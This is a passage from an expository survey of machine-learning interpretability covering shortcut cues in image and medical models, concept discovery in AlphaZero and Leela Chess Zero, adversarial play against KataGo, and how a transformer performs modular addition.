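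Part of the pattern came from the search method. For one network, the surviving pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the image, which Carter and colleagues traced to how the search broke ties. For the larger ImageNet photographs, they used a faster, gradient-based search, and the fragments clustered along the borders. They interpreted this as heavy reliance on backgrounds, but the faster search also favored the edges on CIFAR-10, so it may have produced part of the border pattern. Some of the ImageNet fragments make sense as ordinary shortcuts. The "pizza" fragment traced the plate and the table, and the "giant panda" fragment included bamboo.

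Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, had already found something similar in text. They repeatedly deleted the least important word of a question as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One model read a passage about Nikola Tesla and correctly answered what he had spent John Jacob Astor's money on. When only the word "did" was left of the question, the model still gave the same answer, and its confidence had risen from 0.78 to 0.91. People's scores on this reading test fell from 80.6 with the full questions to 31.7 with the shortened ones.

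The model still had the whole passage, so it may have been using a shortcut, picking the phrase that looked most like an answer and largely ignoring the question. Feng and colleagues put more weight on overconfidence. The model had never been trained to give low confidence on fragments, so they trained it further to do so. The shortest questions that kept their answers grew from 2.3 words to 5.0 on average, while accuracy on ordinary questions went from 77.4% to 78.0%. If the model had needed its response to "did" to answer ordinary questions, accuracy should have dropped. These results are good evidence that much of the strangeness came from feeding the model inputs unlike its training data.

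The results of Carter and colleagues' remedy support the same conclusion. When they trained and tested networks on images with a random fifth of the pixels blanked out, the networks needed larger fragments to reach the same confidence. ResNet18's accuracy fell by about one percentage point on ordinary test photographs and rose by about five on corrupted ones.

### Cues that someone identified

A shortcut stops looking strange once someone identifies the cue behind it. Researchers often call such cases "Clever Hans" behavior, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that careful examination showed Hans was reading the questioner's facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing a face.

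The best-known case in machine learning comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which used heat maps to study an older type of image classifier based on Fisher vectors, statistical summaries of small image patches. For some horse photographs, the heat map highlighted the lower left corner instead of the horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had a text tag there naming the picture's source. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

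A deep neural network trained for the same task focused on the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely affected its output. But it used padding at the image borders to recognize airplanes. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the borders, and for airplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this cue. They found it only after using an automated method called SpRAy to group the heat maps by similarity. Changing the padding then had a strong effect on the network's output.

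They also studied a network that played a pinball video game better than people. Its heat maps didn't highlight the flippers, which could easily be mistaken for a failure of the tool. Recordings of the games showed that the maps were right. The network was nudging the virtual table to roll the ball back and forth over a high-scoring switch indefinitely, without needing the flippers.

Shortcuts in medical models can do more harm. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) recreated the kind of dataset used for several published COVID-19 detectors. The 112,120 negative X-rays came from a single American hospital system, and the 408 positive ones came from scientific publications and websites, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the disease. Networks trained on this dataset did well on held-out images from the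 same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but frequently highlighted the small markers that label the left or right side of the body, whose style differed between the sources. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the direction of the new marker. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect, so disturbing the image does not by itself explain the shift.

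Their results also show a problem with defining shortcuts as cues that fail in a new setting. Networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and differences in how patients were positioned also appeared in both. If such a cue correlates with the diagnosis at every hospital, a network that relies on it will pass an external test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

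Researchers can also check the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each test for a particular cue, such as image sharpness. If a classifier can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The classifiers detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular open dataset, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. This test doesn't show whether a diagnostic model trained on the data would use the shortcuts.

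### Making two cues disagree

The Ferrari with the horse tag is a cue-conflict test. On ordinary images, the intended cue and the suspected shortcut usually point to the same class, so accuracy can't show which one a model follows. Researchers therefore build an image in which the two cues point to different classes. Geirhos and colleagues used an image of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. Standard networks label it "elephant", which indicates that they rely more on texture than on shape.

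The test shows which cue the network follows when the two conflict, but the other cue may matter too. Suppose a network adds up its evidence with a weight of 3 on texture and 2 on shape. It would follow texture whenever the conflicting cues were equally strong, and a researcher might report that it ignores shape, although shape supplies two fifths of the evidence on ordinary photographs. Varying the strength of each cue would reveal this. The test images, like the blanked-out photographs, are also unlike anything in the training data, but each outcome of this test has a clear meaning. The test also requires researchers to think of both cues beforehand.

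### Predictions that experts cannot match

Sometimes nobody can name the cue. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally consider impossible. The networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. AUC is the probability that a network scores a random member of a group above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

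Attempts to explain this result mostly failed, which makes it the strongest candidate for unfamiliar cognition among medical results. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. In most cases, a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. Networks even did well on images filtered to keep only fine detail, with no visible anatomy.

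Race is a social category, though, and many things about a hospital visit can go along with it. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, showed how much this can matter, using ultrasound videos of the heart. Suppose a network recognizes a patient's sex with accuracy a, and that a share b of the White patients are men while the same share of the other patients are women. A network that answers "White" for every apparent man will be right about race with probability

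ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

With a = 0.8, this is 0.5 when the sexes are balanced, 0.68 at b = 0.8 and 0.8 at b = 1, even though the network uses no sign of race. When Duffy and colleagues varied the imbalance in age or sex in this way, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. Varying the racial balance hardly affected predictions of sex. They warn that the result may not apply to other kinds of imaging.

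For chest X-rays, researchers have turned to how hospitals take and process the images. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded each image's structure and kept only the number of pixels at each shade of gray. These counts predicted race with an AUC of up to 0.77. That result used pooled images from several sources with different racial mixes, so the model may partly have been recognizing the source. On MIMIC, the largest of the collections, the same method reached only 0.60.

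*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that technical settings influence models that predict race, partly because of biases in the original clinical datasets. Correcting for these differences also reduced a known tendency to underdiagnose some groups. But the settings probably don't fully explain how the models predict race. When Burns and colleagues restricted the images to one model of scanner and a narrow range of voltage and exposure, networks that saw the full image still reached 0.99.

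Networks can learn to predict race, but a network trained for diagnosis may not use it. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a network to diagnose diseases, froze it, and then trained a small classifier to predict race from its activations. The AUC was 0.64, far below what networks achieve when trained directly on race. As with any probe, even this result shows only that the information is present.

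Cropping the X-rays to a box around the lungs lowered the race AUC on outside data from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen therefore recommend cropping, but the effect is small, and cropping had no effect on data from the original source. Blanking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the race AUC further, to 0.57, but made diagnosis on outside data noticeably worse.

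Newer models that combine images with language raise the same question. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that one such model encodes much more demographic information than radiologists can read from an X-ray, and that it underdiagnoses disease in some groups, including Black women. The encoded information may not cause the underdiagnosis, and showing that it does would require intervening on that information.

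#### Sex from retinal photographs

Researchers had a better chance of identifying the signs in photographs of the retina. A 2018 network predicted patients' sex from these photographs with an AUC of 0.97. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* says ophthalmologists can't do this better than chance. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) noted that nobody had yet replicated the network's result. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) then reported an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 78.6% on photographs from another source. Its results suggested that the fovea, the small central pit of the retina, was an important region.

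Another group started from measurements that eye doctors already understood, such as the paths of blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* summarizes their findings in young adults. Women's retinas had a more oval disc and stronger green and blue tones, and one artery ran closer to the fovea. A simple statistical model that combined such measurements scored 77.9%. This figure is labeled AUC in the summary but accuracy in an abstract listed by UK Biobank, so it can't be compared precisely with the networks' results.

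So people can describe at least part of the difference, even if they can't see it at a glance. Each measurement is ordinary, and the prediction comes from adding up several of them. The networks may use different measurements. To find out, someone would have to alter the disc or the artery in a photograph and see whether a network's prediction changes.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

In most of the successful cases, an explanation tool drew attention to a cue and an experiment then confirmed that the model used it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well such tools work when the user doesn't know what to look for. They planted artificial cues in image datasets and trained models that verifiably relied on them. They then tested attribution maps, scores for human-chosen concepts,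 and rankings of the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

None of the three reliably exposed an unknown cue, and they did especially badly with cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heat map can highlight a source tag because the tag is in one place, but blur covers the whole background. Even an accurate map of a model that relies on blur might just highlight the background, leaving the viewer to work out what about it mattered. The race signal in X-rays is similarly spread out. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions their heat maps highlighted, the AUC dropped but stayed at 0.67 or higher.

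*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations of models that rely on a planted cue with explanations of models that don't. But a hospital with a single trained classifier usually has no clean model to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that attribution maps sometimes falsely indicated that a model depended on a planted cue. A bright spot on a hospital marker is therefore a reason to swap the marker, with random patches as a control, before concluding that the classifier uses it.

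## Concepts found in superhuman game players

The X-ray studies couldn't settle whether networks detect something in the body that people cannot, because many ordinary cues in hospital data might explain the predictions instead. Board games have fewer such cues. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, so its training had no equivalent of a source tag or scanner setting. If it makes a strange move, people can test the move by playing on from there and counting the wins, even if the move makes no sense to them.

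*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives "move 37" as a prominent example. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played this move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move was exceptionally strong and surprised both Lee and the commentators.

Results over many games also measure a player's strength. In chess, a lead of 75 Elo rating points predicts that the stronger player will score about 61%. A high rating is evidence that a program's moves are good, but not that a researcher has correctly explained how the program found them.

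### Clearer concepts, then alien ones

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a conjecture about what to expect inside such a program. The conjecture is from Olah, who co-wrote the standard method for feature visualization, but Hubinger warns that the account is his own interpretation. Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand. Stronger models are harder to understand, and Olah thinks this is because they can't express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer. Olah had found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. He expected this trend to continue up to about human level, after which models would use concepts that are still crisp but alien to people.

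If that is right, an unreadable feature in a weak model is probably a confused concept, while one in a superhuman model may be a good idea that people haven't had. Hubinger suspects that the final decline in interpretability depends on who is interpreting the model, and that a person with enough help from AI might keep understanding the models. The comparison of two image classifiers supports only the rising part of the curve.

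The opposing view is the natural abstractions hypothesis, developed by John Wentworth, which holds that basic features of the world lead almost any capable learner to the same concepts. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* leans the other way, arguing that there may be many useful ways to divide up the world and that people settled on theirs partly because of their needs and brains. Some unfamiliar concepts may also work better than human ones.

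According to the essay, different learners are likely to agree about dogs, since there may be no better way to recognize a dog than by the features people use, but to diverge in physics and mathematics, where people themselves keep replacing their concepts. Chess falls into a third group, concepts that people invent for a particular purpose. The essay considers it much less clear that learners would converge on these, so a self-taught chess program is an interesting test for both sides.

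### Human concepts in a program that never saw a human game

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, note that earlier evidence for shared concepts came from networks trained on human data, often with human categories as labels. AlphaZero was trained without human data or labels. The researchers took concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written functions that score features such as material (the value of the pieces), king safety and mobility. They also added 116 concepts of their own. For each concept, they trained linear probes to predict its value from AlphaZero's activations, at every layer and at many points during training.

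A probe may succeed because the concept is already easy to read off the board, or because any large network, even an untrained one, would make it easy to read. McGrath and colleagues therefore also probed the raw input and the network with its initial random weights. Accuracy was often low for both. During training, it stayed low until around 32,000 steps, when it began to rise quickly with depth. A third check, with random labels, gave a score of zero everywhere. Training had evidently made these human concepts easier to read from the network.

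They then tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the difference in piece counts alone. By 128,000 training steps, the piece values in this simple formula had moved close to the ones people use. Material mattered early in training, and king safety, threats and mobility gained weight later. The researchers didn't change the concepts inside the network to see what happened, so these findings are correlations, but they are hard to explain if AlphaZero's view of chess has nothing in common with the human one.

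The match was weaker in the later layers. For most concepts, the probes stopped improving around the tenth of 20 layers, which suggests that the later layers were choosing moves or computing something not on the list of concepts. Stockfish's material score even became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers as training went on. When McGrath and colleagues broke the activations into recurring patterns without using human labels, most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

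#### Odd results with ordinary causes

Some of the mismatches had an ordinary explanation. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 of these positions where the prediction was too favorable to White, Black's queen could be taken as part of an exchange. They suspect the errors arise because Stockfish and AlphaZero search differently. Stockfish searches further ahead during exchanges, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for the captures. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for some of them.

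Other oddities are due to chance. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of 86% to 89%, while the other two gave the second reply 89% to 93%. Someone who had seen only one network might have thought it had discovered that one reply was better.

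AlphaZero and human players also took different paths to mastery. Chess has 20 possible first moves, so a network that gives each the same probability has an entropy of log₂20, or 4.32 bits. AlphaZero started there, and its entropy fell to 2.86 bits as it came to favor certain moves. In recorded human play, entropy rose from 0.33 bits in the earliest centuries, when almost everyone opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, to 1.87 bits in top-level games at the end of the twentieth century.

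In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from a different network, describing its later layers as drifting toward alien representations. The network is a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. Their probes detected human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50% to 65% by layer 15 of 18.

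The drop fits Olah's conjecture but is weak evidence for it. A layer where the move is nearly decided may no longer need to encode who controls the center, and a network can drop a human concept without replacing it with a stranger one. When the researchers trained probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, accuracy for knight outposts (a strong square for a knight) fell from 84% to 72%. They took this to mean that the network relies on memorized patterns. It may also mean that the probes had learned something particular to ordinary positions.

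### Looking for what people don't know

A probe can only find concepts that somebody has already thought of. To find others, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search. Before each move, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations and chooses the line of play it rates highest. The rejected lines start from the same board, so the differences between a chosen line and a rejected one may include the reason for the choice.

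They looked for a direction in the network's activations that was higher along the chosen line. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen and rejected lines, the concept vector v is the solution to

minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

Minimizing the sum of absolute values makes v sparse by pushing most of its entries to zero. Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary. To narrow down the solution, they also added rejected lines that branched off later.

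Suppose a layer has only three activations. Subtracting the rejected line's activations from the chosen line's gives (2, 1, −1) in one comparison and (2, −1, 1) in another. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so v must score the chosen line at least 1 higher than the rejected line. The answer is (0.5, 0, 0). Only the first activation gets a nonzero weight, because the second and third were each higher for the chosen line in one comparison and lower in the other.

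This calculation nearly always returns a vector. One of the layers Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 activations. If there are fewer comparisons than that and none is a linear combination of the others, some vector satisfies them all, even if the comparisons are unrelated. A vector found this way is therefore only a candidate, and it may be an artifact of having far more numbers to adjust than comparisons to satisfy. The researchers say that many candidates were already known to people or applied to only a single position.

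### Two filters

The first filter tests whether the concept can be taught to another network. Schut and colleagues searched for other positions where the same vector separated the chosen line from a rejected one. They used these positions, which they call prototypes, to teach and test a student network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest to pick the same best move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. It could already play chess but apparently had not learned how to handle these positions.

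The student trained on some of the prototypes, adjusting its move probabilities to match the teacher's, and was then tested on prototypes it hadn't seen. A second student trained on the teacher's moves in random positions from AlphaZero's games. This comparison is needed because training on a much stronger player's moves should help whatever the positions are. For the concepts Schut and colleagues show, the first student improved considerably more. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought it to a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach through self-play.

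This tests for method artifacts because a meaningless vector would select positions with no common idea. Training the student network on half of them would then help with the other half no more than training it on random positions. The student is trained only on positions and moves, so it can't benefit from a quirk of the calculation that produced the vector unless that quirk selects positions that belong together.

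The prototypes could belong together for a trivial reason, though, such as all coming from the same opening. A student might then do well on new ones by learning a few typical moves. Students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so at least part of the benefit came from prototypes being good training material in general. The gain on a concept's own test set therefore can't all be credited to that concept.

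Schut and colleagues report that this stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They give that figure in connection with their rule for choosing a student that rarely agrees with the teacher, so it is unclear how many candidates failed because the teaching itself didn't work, and the figure doesn't show that 97.6% were artifacts.

#### Is the concept new to people?

Before applying a second filter, Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. They ran 17,184 positions from each set of games through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the resulting activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe them. For example, if three activations always have the pattern (a, b, a + b), the rank is two, because the third is the sum of the first two.

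| Where they measured | Rank for human games | Rank for AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games had a rank about 5% higher than human games at layer 19, though their rank at the input was slightly lower. Schut and colleagues took this as a sign that layers 19 and 23 might contain concepts that are absent from human games. Rank is a loose measure of this, because an extra direction need not correspond to a concept, and the network's responses to AlphaZero's games might vary more simply because it trained on games like them. Running the same comparison on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the gap comes from the positions and the architecture.

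The second filter applies the idea to individual vectors. Schut and colleagues extracted the main directions from the human games and from AlphaZero's, then measured how well the first k directions from each set could reconstruct a concept vector. The novelty score is the reconstruction error with human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's. For example, if k = 1 and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), the human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1), the squared errors are 0.64 and 0.36, so the score is 0.28. A vector passed only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the vectors left after the first filter. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

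An artifact of the network's general layout should be about as easy to rebuild from either set of games, so this filter should remove some of those artifacts too. It is less stringent than the first filter. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, which may give its directions an advantage whether or not the concept is new. The filter would also count an idea as novel if people know it well but seldom get to use it in their games.

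As another safeguard, Schut and colleagues drew the concepts from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed on the best move. Concepts found in these positions were probably learned late in training rather than basic ones.

#### What the filters throw away

Both filters also discard concepts that AlphaZero may use. The first removes a real concept if the student can't learn it from a few examples, and the second removes anything that shows up equally well in human games. The search represents each concept as a single, sparse direction, so it can miss one that the network represents in a curved or spread-out way. It also uses one concept to explain each plan, although a plan may depend on several together.

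Schut and colleagues' method favors concepts that can be taught, so we can't use it to determine how many of AlphaZero's concepts are alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's strict sense. It could only show that some unfamiliar concepts are learnable, which they had to test with people.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without being told what the concepts were. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

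| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The last score comes from *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study. The version published in 2025 lists the score as 7 of 15, which would be 47%, but still gives the gain as six percentage points. Either way, the four players solved 13 puzzles before the lessons and 24 after.

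One puzzle shows the difficulty they faced. A grandmaster, playing White, moved a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to chase it away, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had picked. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so the extra bishop move was useful even though it looked like a waste of time. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total. This sacrifice leaves White better off if the pawn has advanced, but otherwise White's position is lost.

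The pawn makes this a good example of a strange move with a checkable reason. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero may differ from people mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant in a given position. For example, it puts less emphasis on material. A graph relating this concept to known ones linked it to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. The concept is a fairly mild case of unfamiliar cognition because it combines ideas that people already had.

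#### How much the scores prove

The improvement is encouraging, but it was measured in four people, using about 50 puzzles before and after. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be gains about 5% of the time.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles must vary more than it implies. With whole-number scores, the standard error must be at least 0.3, which puts the average gain less than three standard errors above zero, instead of seven.

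The puzzles used before the lessons had to differ from those used after, so they were randomly assigned to the two sets. Random assignment removes systematic bias, but with so few puzzles, one set could easily have been harder than the other by chance.

A more serious gap is that no grandmaster took both tests without the lessons in between. The grandmasters might simply have learned to expect unnatural moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possible priming effect, but think top players are less susceptible to it because they look for unusual ideas anyway. The experiment with student networks controlled for this by training some of them on AlphaZero's moves in random positions. A similar control for people would show one group AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, then test everyone on the same concept.

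The scoring also measures agreement with AlphaZero, which isn't quite the same as playing well. In the Ruy Lopez, two copies of the program could strongly prefer different but equally good moves, and the concepts in this study came from positions where two versions had disagreed. A grandmaster who found a good move other than AlphaZero's would have scored zero. Another strong engine could have scored the answers independently.

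If people can learn an idea from positions that a vector picked out, the vector probably tracks something useful about chess. But even a perfect result would not have shown that AlphaZero uses that direction when it chooses a move. The 2023 preprint includes a test that amplifies concepts inside AlphaZero, using concepts that people had already labeled. Researchers would need to run the same test on the unlabeled concepts.

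### Look-ahead inside the network

Other researchers have intervened directly in chess networks. Most of this work uses Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. Like AlphaZero, it normally combines a network with a search, but the network plays strongly on its own. The network is a transformer that processes the board's 64 squares much as a language model processes words.

In 2024 Jenner and colleagues found that this network looks ahead on its own. They slightly altered the board, for instance by removing a piece, and patched the resulting activations into a run on the original board, one square at a time. Activations on the destination square of the third move (the player's second, after the opponent's reply) had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. A heat map of the network would therefore highlight a square that seems unrelated to the move it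 is about to make. The highlighted square reflects the network calculating ahead, as human players do, but it would look like an error to someone who didn't know this.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the search for information about future moves to the fifth and seventh moves. Information about the seventh was faint, but probes still recovered it better from the trained network than from an untrained one. The network also represented alternative lines. When Cruz corrupted the squares that mattered for one winning line, the network often switched to another.

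The mechanism varied a lot with the type of position. One attention head, a part of the network that carries information between squares, was very important in puzzles where the opponent would recapture on the square of the first move, but much less important in others. Someone who had studied only one kind of puzzle could easily have mistaken a specialized mechanism for the network's general method.

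#### Solutions that the network finds and drops

Finding a sound calculation inside the network doesn't show that it determines the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, cut the network off after each layer and fed the activations straight to the part that outputs moves, to see what the network would have played at that stage. This method can give meaningless results, because the output part was trained only on the last layer's activations. But the moves made sense and got stronger with depth, from a rating of 351 at the input to 2,268 for the full network.

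In many puzzles with one clearly winning move, a middle layer of the network had the right answer but the final output was different. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. In their sample of 8,648, most solutions required a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. About half of the solutions that ended in checkmate took only two moves.

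With so many layers, one of them might produce the right move by luck. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner's tests on the forgotten puzzles and found much the same look-ahead as in solved ones. Probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In addition, 63% of the forgotten puzzles were still solved just before the final feed-forward layer.

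The later layers put increasing weight on safety, such as reducing the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations at layer 13 against that preference, the network solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. Random pushes had much less effect. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same push led the network to solve 519 it had previously missed and miss 129 it had previously solved. The network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had previously got right, so the push did more than restore dropped answers. Still, the results are good evidence that a learned preference for safe moves can override a correct calculation.

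The network's own evaluation suggests that those quiet moves are mistakes rather than deep strategy. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move it chose. The training objective doesn't explain the choice, because the search that generates Leela's training targets would have put an average of 93% of its weight on the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that playing safe works well in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it fails.

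*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined one such failure by using sparse dictionaries to break the network's computation into features. White could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. Turning features off showed that the network had correctly passed along the information that a bishop supported the mating queen. But it had given too much weight to a defensive consideration involving one of the pawns.

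Many of the features had recognizable meanings. Three players rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how consistently each feature responded. The features that replaced the network's feed-forward layers averaged 4.15, compared with 2.05 for single neurons. Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for some features and checked them against chess positions. For one feature, which they describe as marking squares of the same color as the player's king, the rule held every time the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 8.6% of the cases that fit the rule. The description was accurate but too broad, and no one has yet named the other conditions that determine when the feature responds.

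### When the superhuman player is wrong

Go programs make larger errors of this kind. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat the opponent.

In this attack, the opponent lets KataGo surround a small group of stones with a ring of its own, then slowly encircles the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until it is too late to save it, and the capture of so many stones loses the game. Ignoring the threat is a mistake, but a person watching might assume that KataGo has seen further ahead than they have. Human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help.

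The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that it wasn't trained against. These programs had converged on a mistake, even though agreement among strong programs would normally count as support for an unfamiliar judgment, especially on the view that capable systems converge on what is true.

Schut and colleagues' filters might not catch such a mistake either. An earlier version of KataGo could probably learn to ignore encircled rings as the finished program does, which would make the idea teachable. The idea might also pass as novel, because these rings are rare in human games. If researchers counted KataGo's move as the correct answer, a Go master who learned to ignore the threat would score higher.

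## Strange mechanisms that proved to be real

A strange move by a strong Go program may be an insight or a blunder, and people can't always tell which. Addition is easier to study because everyone knows the right answers, so the only open question is how a network gets them. Researchers have found networks adding in some ways that look very odd, but these findings have held up in tests that an artifact would probably have failed.

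### Adding by rotation

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where three hours after 11 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorized those pairs and only much later began to get the others right. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the network and found that it turned the numbers into angles and added the angles.

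The method is easier to follow modulo 7, where a full turn has seven steps of 51.4° each. To add 5 and 4, the network needs the cosine and sine of the combined angle, which it can get from the sum formulas:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The number 5 is at α = 257.1°, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The number 4 is at β = 205.7°, with cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434. The angle-addition formulas give a cosine of −0.223 and a sine of 0.975 for α + β, which is equivalent to 102.9°, or two steps. The answer is therefore 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. To choose it, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the sum, which is 1 for the right answer, 0.62 for its two neighbors and less for the rest.

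Modulo 113, the steps around the circle are so small that the answers next to the right one score almost as high. The network solves this by using several circles with different step sizes. On the circle with frequency k, the number a is at an angle of 360° × ka/113, and the network mainly used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the k = 14 circle alone, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. If the five circles count equally, the right answer totals 5 and that wrong one totals 1.4.

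Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a sum of waves, so finding waves in a network is unremarkable by itself. But an arbitrary list needs all 56 frequencies, while the network's representation of its inputs had significant strength at only six, and its later parts used five of those. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounted for at least 85% of the neuron's variation.

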